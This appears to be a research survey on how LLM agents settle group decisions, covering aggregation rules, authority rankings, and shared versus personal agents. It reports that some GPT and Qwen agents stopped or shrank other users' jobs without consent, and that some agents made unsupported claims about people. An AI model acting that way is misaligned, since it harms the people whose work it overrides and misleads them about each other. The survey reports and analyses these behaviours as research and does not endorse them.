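The models GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each answered every case under three sets of instructions, giving 18,000 responses. The first set only asked for a joint recommendation. The second left the user in control of the trade-off and told the model to consult them if reasonable approaches led to different choices. The third authorised the model to choose an approach and asked for a brief explanation.

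When the two rules disagreed and nobody had said who should choose, the models recommended one option in 93% to 98% of cases. When the user delegated the choice, they always recommended one. When the user kept control, they recommended an option in only one of 3,600 responses, and almost always showed which rule led to which option and prompted the user to decide.

The sharp contrast is less surprising than it looks because the models were following explicit instructions. More usefully, the results show that the models can recognise and explain a real trade-off but rarely do so unless asked. Some also asked too often instead of making a recommendation. When both people had the same favourite, GPT recommended it every time, but Qwen still held back 17% of the time. When the favourites differed but the sum and maximin agreed, GPT made a recommendation only 1% of the time, Qwen 20% and Claude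 65%. This caution isn't necessarily a mistake, since some other rule might have disagreed in those cases, though a group would soon tire of it.

Letting the models choose the rule left the outcome unpredictable. The table shows how often they picked the option with the highest sum when maximin favored a different one. Nearly all their other choices in these cases matched maximin.

| Model | Random ratings, no instruction | Random ratings, delegated | Film ratings, no instruction | Film ratings, delegated |
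|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 79% | 56% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44% | 53% | 27% | 41% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59% | 81% | 61% | 86% |

GPT appears to choose the plan with the highest total utility consistently on the random ratings, but only about half the time on the films. Delegation led Claude and Qwen to favour the sum more, perhaps because the sum is easy to defend in a brief explanation, but it led GPT to favour the sum less on the random ratings.

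A model can also match maximin without using it. In one of Du's cases, the first person rates the options 0, 4, 1, 4 and 2, and the second rates them 4, 2, 9, 4 and 2. The third option has the highest sum, 10, and the fourth is next with 8. When the user delegated the choice, GPT and Qwen picked the third option and Claude picked the fourth. Maximin favours the fourth option, but so does Nash welfare, by 16 to 9.

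The models also sometimes answered the same request differently. When Du repeated a request that didn't say who should choose, GPT picked a different option in 8% of cases, Qwen in 10% and Claude in 20%. Describing the options as restaurants or trips raised the rates to about 15% for GPT and 14% to 18% for Qwen, while Claude's stayed at 20% to 24%. The person at the keyboard, unlike the rest of the group, can therefore ask again if they dislike the answer and may well get a different one.

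The user who chooses the rule also has a stake in the answer. In Du's example, the first set of ratings belongs to the user who is typing. If the model asks this user whether to maximise the total or protect the less satisfied person, the user is choosing between an option they rate 1 and one they rate 4. Letting the user keep control is a good safeguard against the model's arbitrary choices, but it gives the other person no say.

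### When some people have more authority

Groups don't always want to treat everyone equally. According to Masthoff, a tourist guide program called Intrigue gave extra weight to children and disabled visitors when it combined preferences. In a company, a director's instruction usually overrides an intern's.

Yang and colleagues allow for this in two ways. Their weighted sum can give some people larger weights, and hard constraints can rule out some actions entirely. For example, the agent may not satisfy a request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with higher authority, or reveal private information to anyone without permission.

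Enough people with opposing preferences can outvote a weighted preference, but not one protected by a constraint. If Cal's ratings count more than five times as much as each of the others', the three friends go on Cal's favourite trip, the city. If two more people with Ana's tastes join them, Cal's weight must exceed 11 to produce the same result. Under a constraint that puts Cal's preferences first, the group goes to the city however many people join. Constraints therefore suit matters where the number of people on each side shouldn't affect the decision, such as a severe allergy, while weights suit matters of degree.

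Yang and colleagues tested whether models respect a given ranking by writing scenarios in which several employees send requests to an assistant at the same time. Each employee has an authority level, from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a chief executive. The model must list the requests it should accept and then carry them out. The selection score falls when the model accepts a request it should refuse or refuses one it should accept.

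Gemini 3 Pro had the highest selection score of the 26 models, at 97 out of 100, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both at 96.9. These three models correctly carried out 89% to 93% of the requests they accepted. GPT-5.2 scored only 57 on selection, largely because it accepted fewer than half of the requests it should have. An assistant can fail a ranked group by ignoring junior people's requests that conflict with no one else's, as well as by disobeying the boss.

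Nearly all the models followed instructions less accurately when the users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% to 87%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 86% to 62%. Yang and colleagues conclude that conflict between users impairs the models, but their control experiments make this doubtful for two of the four models they checked. In these experiments, the model saw only one user's request, and for the conflict scenarios that user was the one with the highest authority.

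| Model | No conflict, all users | No conflict, one user | Conflict, all users | Conflict, one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 87% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 86% | 77% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 61% | 50% | 56% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69% | 67% | 60% | 71% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were less accurate in the conflict scenarios even with no other users to disagree, probably because the tasks in those scenarios were harder for them. The two weaker models did better without the other users, so conflict does seem to have lowered their performance.

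Spelling out the ranking did not reliably improve accuracy. When Yang and colleagues added to the prompt a verified list of roles and a procedure for resolving conflicts, Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose by 7 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 6. The changes for the other two models were within the margin of error.

Another test checked whether models assume that senior people are in charge. The prompt gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title, with the explanation that authority followed ownership of the task. Three models did as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 7 points. This matters for ordinary groups, where the person responsible for a decision is often not the most senior. If Cal is organising the weekend, an agent shouldn't defer to Ana just because she mentions being a company director.

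Yang and colleagues warn that their fixed hierarchy is a feature of the test, not a recommendation. They think authority should come from explicit policies based on ownership, delegation or consent, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions. A group could give people authority over particular matters. For example, the driver could decide when to stop for a rest, and the person with the allergy could veto restaurants, without either having a larger say in where everyone goes.

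### Default, question, delegation or vote

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to set one rule for everybody. Early group recommenders worked this way, with quite different rules. PolyLens, which suggested films, used maximin because its designers assumed that a small group is as happy as its least happy member. MusicFX, which chose music for a company gym, removed stations that somebody hated. It squared people's ratings to widen the gap between popular and less popular stations, then drew at random from the top of the list. Masthoff notes that nobody had investigated how well these rules worked compared with others.

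If the rule is fixed, everyone can know it before they state their preferences, and nobody can choose it to suit themselves. A fixed rule also lets the agent work out which questions are worth asking. But the surveys give no reason to think that one rule will suit every group, and a developer who picks one is making a moral choice for people who may never hear of it.

The agent could ask the group instead, provided that people understand the question. In *With friends like these, who needs explanations?*, Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025) used the sum, maximin or approval voting to make recommendations for groups with one dissenting member, and showed them to participants. The rule significantly affected both how well participants thought they understood the recommendation and how well they actually did. For maximin, participants read that no group member had a real problem with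 the choice. This explanation is easy to read but can be false, because the least bad option may still make somebody miserable.

It would be clearer to describe how the plans would affect each person. The agent could tell the friends that choosing the cabin over the hike would lower Ana's and Ben's scores by two points each and raise Cal's by three. Du's results suggest that current models can do something like this if their instructions require it. The agent should ask everyone, but only when reasonable rules would select different plans.

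Letting the agent choose the rule takes the least effort, but it is the hardest option to defend on present evidence because the outcome depends on which company's model the group uses, how someone words the request and, in some cases, chance. The group could reduce these problems by making the agent commit to a rule before it sees anyone's ratings and then apply that rule with code. But then the agent is doing little more than proposing a default rule, which the group might as well discuss.

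Voting on the rule achieves little once people know which plan each rule would select. Ana and Ben both like the hike best, so they will vote for the sum, which selects it. Cal will vote for maximin, which selects the city trip. The sum wins two to one, just as the hike would have in a direct vote on the plans.

The vote means more if the friends hold it before anyone suggests a trip, or if the rule will cover a whole year of weekends, because they then have to consider how it would feel to be on the losing side. This helps less if Cal already knows that Ana and Ben usually agree, since Cal then has good reason to reject the sum.

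### A rule for choosing the rule

A vote on the rule also needs a rule of its own. Majority rule is one of the methods in dispute, so using it here would need its own justification. If the friends vote on that, the same question comes up again. Du cites a 2026 paper by Berker and colleagues, *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, as part of recent work on formalising such choices.

Using an aggregation rule to choose the aggregation rule doesn't settle the friends' dispute. Suppose they treat the sum, Nash welfare and maximin as three options, each worth as much to each friend as the plan it selects. The options score 20, 19 and 15 under the sum, 90, 224 and 125 under Nash welfare, and 1, 4 and 5 under maximin, so each rule selects itself. Any rule that scores each plan separately and picks the highest score does the same, apart from ties, because the plan it scores highest is always among the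 options. Each friend can go on defending the rule they started with, however many times they repeat this.

Picking one of the three rules at random would be worse for Ana and Cal than choosing the cabin, and no better for Ben. It would give them expected utilities of about (7.7, 7, 3.3), compared with (8, 7, 4) for the cabin.

Unanimous agreement stops the regress. If everybody prefers having a particular rule to having none, then adopting it is better under any higher rule that respects the Pareto principle, so the friends don't need to choose a higher rule. They don't have to think the rule is ideal. Cal might prefer maximin but still accept Nash welfare for the year to avoid an argument every Friday. An agent could therefore propose a default before discussing any particular trip, show how it would have settled a few past or invented cases, and use it only if nobody objects. If somebody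 objects, the group has to bargain over the rule, and what each person would do without an agreement matters again.

This works for friends because any of them can decline to take part. Employees who share a scheduling agent, or children whose parents plan the holiday, can't easily refuse. For them, the regress usually ends with an institution that already has authority, such as an employer, a family or a court. The agent can't make that authority legitimate, but it can tell the people affected which rule it is using, who chose it and how to challenge it.

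## Is one shared agent better than one agent per person?

Ana, Ben and Cal could share one agent that plans their weekend, or each could have a personal agent and let the three agents work out a plan together. With separate agents, a rule that everyone has accepted is of little use unless some agent has enough information and authority to apply it.

### What each arrangement offers

A shared agent receives every request, so it can weigh Cal's gain from the cabin against Ana's and Ben's losses. Ana's personal agent has only her ratings. Unless the other agents send it more information, it may never propose the cabin, because the cabin is nobody's favourite.

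The case for personal agents is mainly about loyalty and privacy. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao et al., 2026) describes research that treats an assistant as a delegate who owes its user care, loyalty and confidentiality. A shared agent can't be loyal to Cal in this sense, because a gain for Cal may be a loss for Ana or Ben. It can at best be impartial, and Cal may reasonably want an agent whose job is to argue against the hike.

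Privacy can also help a person in bargaining. When Ana and Ben could go climbing without Cal, Nash's solution picked the hike. But suppose Cal had his own agent, and it hid that he had no other plans. If the others believed he had an invitation worth 2 points, they would have to drop the hike and settle on the cabin, though Ana's agent can bluff too.

### Four things to share

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator serving everybody with a separate agent for each user, using 77 scenarios in four simulated environments. In some teams of separate agents, the agents could message each other, and in others they could not. Most scenarios ran 20 times under each arrangement.

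In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers have queues of computing jobs and share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that AI companies use to set charges for their models. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. Nadia's jobs supply evidence for a launch decision on Monday, Viktor's are for a paper, Omar's refresh a routine dashboard, and Rosa writes that hers can wait until Friday. The agents never see the values assigned to the jobs for scoring, so they must infer priorities from messages like these. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best achievable.

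The merge queue has a similar score. Four programmers each want a fix tested and added to shared software before a deadline, but the one or two machines that run the tests can't finish all four in time.

The clinic is fully booked. Urgent patients call during the morning, and an agent can fit one in only by moving someone else's routine appointment. The agent succeeds if the urgent patient gets in by their deadline and the displaced patient gets a new appointment. The teams here have 17 to 52 agents, one for each caller.

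In the last environment, personal assistants arrange a joint food order, restaurant booking or trip for 4 to 16 people. One person has a particular request, and the score is how often the final order or booking meets it.

These are the average results for two Anthropic models, with teams that could communicate:

| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
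|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Personal assistants | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

Silent teams did very badly in two environments. With the shared budget, they reached only 7% for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5, and silent personal assistants rarely honoured the request. But in the clinic, silent teams did at least as well as communicating ones for four of the five models. On the runs that both kinds of team completed, Opus 5 reached 81% without messages and about 70% with them. The clinic's agents could still read each other's notes on patients' records, which may have been all the communication they needed.

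The clinic results also depend on how the facts arrive. In half the scenarios, each patient explains everything in one call, and in the rest the facts come in pieces. For example, Dennis Ashfold, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, calls to postpone next week's blood test. Just over an hour later, his daughter tells a different agent that a dentist has put him on an antibiotic, which means he needs the test today. When patients explained everything at once, the team of GPT-5.6-sol agents succeeded 93% of the time and its coordinator 97%. When the facts came in pieces, the team fell to 57% and the coordinator only to 93%. Opus 5's team trailed its coordinator by 12 to 14 points in both cases.

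### How the teams failed

With the shared budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. The jobs start automatically, so if every agent waits for another to cut something, the budget goes to whichever jobs happen to be running.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so the group total can be high even when agents act in ways that the owner of a cancelled job would resent.

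In the clinic, when Opus 5's teams failed a patient whose facts were scattered, some agent had all the facts by the end of the run in 80% of cases, so missing information wasn't the main problem. Usually an agent had booked the patient on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered an alternative, such as a place on the waiting list. In over half of their failures, no agent ever had all the facts.

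The personal assistants often acted too soon. In one scenario, four colleagues have a $92 dinner budget. Darius, who has coeliac disease, would rather have two cheap sides than expensive gluten-free dishes, so that the others can eat properly. Across all the scenarios, the agent that placed the order had been sent a request like this in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. Agents also made changes that went against the request in 65% to 77% of runs, and in more than half of the runs with Claude models, at least one agent made an unsupported claim about a person. Paliskara and colleagues don't establish whether these changes and claims caused the failures.

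### What rescued them

For the shared budget, the remedy was to add a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. When the lead was told to rank jobs strictly by value for the resources they used, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not. This worked even when the lead could only advise and the researchers' own agents kept control of the jobs.

Merge-queue teams reached 97% of the best plan, more than their coordinators did, when everyone knew the release manager's order of priority and a lead dropped the lowest-ranked fix at the start. A lead without any guidance made results worse in the hardest scenario, where Opus 5's score fell from 65% to 38%.

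In the clinic, a few extra instructions raised success from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5, well above both coordinators. Every agent had to look for a routine appointment to move before offering the patient anything else, act on news about a patient even if it came from a relative, and book before ending the call.

These comparisons favour the teams because the coordinators had neither the clinic instructions nor the release manager's order. With the shared budget, the lead was also warned against aiming for equal shares, while the coordinator's instructions ended "Do your best for everyone." A coordinator with the same help might have improved as much. The choice of clinic scenarios, however, favoured the coordinator, because during development Paliskara and colleagues selected ones where a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed 80% of the time.

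However, the same models, still working as separate agents, did much better once someone had decided whose request should give way. So the teams' poor results in these three environments seem to come more from having no one responsible for setting priorities than from a lack of ability.

Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which the personal assistants had failed, and found that letting only one agent place the order made no real difference. Opus 5 honoured the request in 47% of these reruns, compared with 46% when nothing had changed. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73%, and adding visible notes and sign-offs raised it to 79%. These figures aren't comparable with the coordinator's 88%, because the reruns included only failed cases. In new runs, house rules such as "consult everybody before ordering" raised the rate for Opus 5's team from 44% to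 58%.

### More output is not the same as more fairness

Two of the four scores measure total output weighted by importance, so they are closer to group utility than to fairness. In Nadia's scenario, the budget would cover all of her jobs and the best five of Viktor's ten, leaving Omar and Rosa with nothing. Nadia would get 100% of the value she wanted and Viktor 82%. The Jain index, which is 1 when everyone does equally well, would be about 0.5. But Omar wrote that the agent could drop as many of his jobs as necessary, and Rosa was happy to wait, so this unequal plan may well be the right one.

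Paliskara and colleagues calculated the Jain index for the shared-budget scenarios with four users and found that Opus 5 spread outcomes more evenly than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models. They drew no conclusion about whether coordinators are fairer than teams. The calculation excludes runs in which all four users got nothing, an outcome that is equal but useless.

The personal-assistant score measures whether the group respects one person's wish, and Darius wants to get less than the others. In the order that follows his wish, his food costs $15.40 and the most expensive meal costs $26.50. If we measured fairness by dividing the lowest price by the highest, this order would score only 58%, and an agent could improve the score by ignoring his wish.

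The experiments hardly test agents' loyalty to individual users. Each clinic agent handles one caller but works for the clinic and follows its procedures. The programmers' agents had instructions to get the most valuable set of fixes through, even if their own user's fix had to wait. An agent devoted only to its own user might have made the teams' results worse, or served that user better at the group's expense.

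The scores also don't measure how much personal information the coordinator sees. To order dinner, it can open every colleague's health file, while Darius's own assistant can open only his. Some groups would accept a worse dinner to avoid giving one agent that much access.

### Scheduling with private calendars

Zou and colleagues measured this loss of privacy. In each of their 90 tasks, five agents each have a private calendar with 16 time slots. They must schedule five meetings one after another, and each meeting involves three of the five users. The calendars are mostly full, so a new meeting often displaces something. The penalty for moving an errand is always 1 point in half the tasks and 1, 2 or 3 points in the other half.

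The benchmark scores each agent on three kinds of cost, besides counting the meetings it schedules:

- Excess cost is the disruption to the agent's own user beyond what that user would bear in the cheapest overall schedule. A solver that can see every calendar works out that schedule.
- Fairness cost is the distance between the user's excess and the average excess in the group. If one user has an excess of 5 and the other four have none, the average is 1, so the fairness cost is 4 for the first user and 1 for each of the others.
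- Privacy leakage is how much the other agents learn about which slots are taken. If an agent starts at 50% for a slot and correctly becomes 90% sure, that adds 0.4.

The fairness measure treats the schedule with the smallest total burden as the fair one. If that schedule puts every disruption on Cal, agents that follow it exactly are scored as perfectly fair. The measure therefore shows only whether people equally share the extra burden from departing from that schedule, not the whole burden.

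When all errands cost the same, the seven models had similar excess costs, between 0.18 and 0.44. They differed more when costs varied:

| Model | Meetings scheduled | Excess cost | Fairness cost | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.36 | 0.75 | 8.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 8.6 |
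| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.6 |

GPT-5.4 Mini had by far the highest excess and fairness costs. It reported free slots about as often as the other models, but mentioned its user's costs or constraints only 6% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. Zou and colleagues infer that the other agents therefore lacked the information they needed to share burdens fairly. Excess cost includes disruption to the agent's own user, so withholding this information seems to have hurt the user it was meant to protect. The agents' instructions forbade them to share cost figures and allowed only general remarks about difficulty, so GPT-5.4 Mini may have followed them more strictly than the other models did.

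Privacy and fairness don't always conflict. Llama 4 Maverick leaked the least private information and had the lowest excess and fairness costs. But it missed 23% of its meetings, and its costs may be low partly because meetings that never happen don't displace anything.

In one simple program used for comparison, every participant sends the organiser a cost for each slot, and the organiser picks the slot with the lowest cost. On the tasks with varied costs, this program scheduled every meeting, with an excess cost of 0.32 and a fairness cost of 0.67. Another program leaked nothing, but scheduled only 49% of the meetings and had an excess cost of 2.08. So agents probably have to reveal how inconvenient each slot is, but they don't have to reveal why, and Zou and colleagues saw no agent disclose the private reason for an appointment. A group could therefore keep its personal agents and have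 them send only the costs to a small shared program.

The study shows where personal agents waste time and goodwill, but it had no language model coordinator with access to every calendar, so it doesn't show how much of that waste such a coordinator would prevent.

### Travellers who negotiate

Personal agents may reach better agreements if they can tell how much the others care. *MIND* (Do, Yoon and Jung, 2026) tests this in 201 negotiations between two to four simulated travellers. Each traveller rates the strength of its preferences from 1 to 10, and the others can't see these ratings. In the standard version, the agents argue and vote. In the MIND version, an agent's tone also reflects the strength of its preference, and the others estimate that strength before deciding whether to push, compromise or yield. Their estimates were within two points of the true rating 90% of the time. If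 there is no majority after three rounds, the traveller with the strongest preference wins.

| Measure | Standard debate | MIND |
|---|---|---|
| Total satisfaction | 18.03 | 19.96 |
| Jain index | 0.6849 | 0.6838 |
| Preferences granted | 25.8% | 23.9% |
| Agreements without the fallback | 82.7% | 93.2% |

Better negotiation raised total satisfaction by 11%, measured as the sum of the strengths of the preferences that the agreements satisfy. Travellers got slightly fewer of their wishes, but they gave up weak preferences and secured strong ones. Satisfaction remained about as unequally distributed as before. For two travellers, a Jain index of 0.68 means that one is about five times as satisfied as the other.

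The gain also depends on travellers being honest about how strong their preferences are. The simulated travellers don't exaggerate, because each agent's tone follows the preference strength that Do and colleagues assigned to that agent. Real travellers who learned that the strongest preference breaks a deadlock would soon start exaggerating theirs.

### A mediator or a formula

Personal agents that have exchanged their users' wishes still need a way to reach a decision. A language model could mediate, or a program could aggregate the wishes with a fixed formula. *Multi-Stakeholder Alignment in LLM-Powered Collaborative AI Systems* (Uchoa, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) examined AI tutoring, where students, parents, teachers and institutions often want different things. The same team compared the two methods in 2026. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the comparison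 showed mediation can favour marginalised groups, while aggregation tends to maximise overall utility.

That doesn't mean formulas neglect minorities. As Forster and colleagues point out, the comparison covered only one method of aggregation, and its stakeholders were synthetic. Maximin is also a formula, and a group can use it to protect Cal without a mediator.

A mediator can also consider the reasons behind a rating, such as a bad knee or a dislike of mud, but it may not give them the right weight. Forster and colleagues list several weaknesses of language models that decide together, including a bias towards agents that speak first and domination by the more articulate ones. If each person brings their own agent, the latter could favour whoever can afford the best model.

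### What simulated people can't show

The people in all these experiments are simulated. A simulated Cal follows a script and never refuses to come, sulks on the hike, or lies to get a plan he prefers. Zou and colleagues explicitly assume that agents report truthfully. Such tests can measure whether a plan matches a list of preferences, but not whether real people would accept it or think it fair.

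In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied 879 people who met in groups of three to discuss how to divide a donation budget among charities. The donations were real and totaled $7,200, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence on where the money went. A language model facilitated the five-minute discussion in most rounds.

The facilitators didn't significantly improve agreement. Participants still preferred having one, mainly because the discussion felt more inclusive, although neither surveys nor transcripts showed that people took part more equally. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported more trust in the process in the conditions where this happened.

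A group's approval is therefore weak evidence that a shared agent has treated everyone fairly. These facilitators could only talk, since each participant still submitted their own division of the money. An agent that makes the decision itself could influence the outcome more, and Ana, Ben and Cal might not notice. A personal agent could check the shared agent's plan on Cal's behalf.
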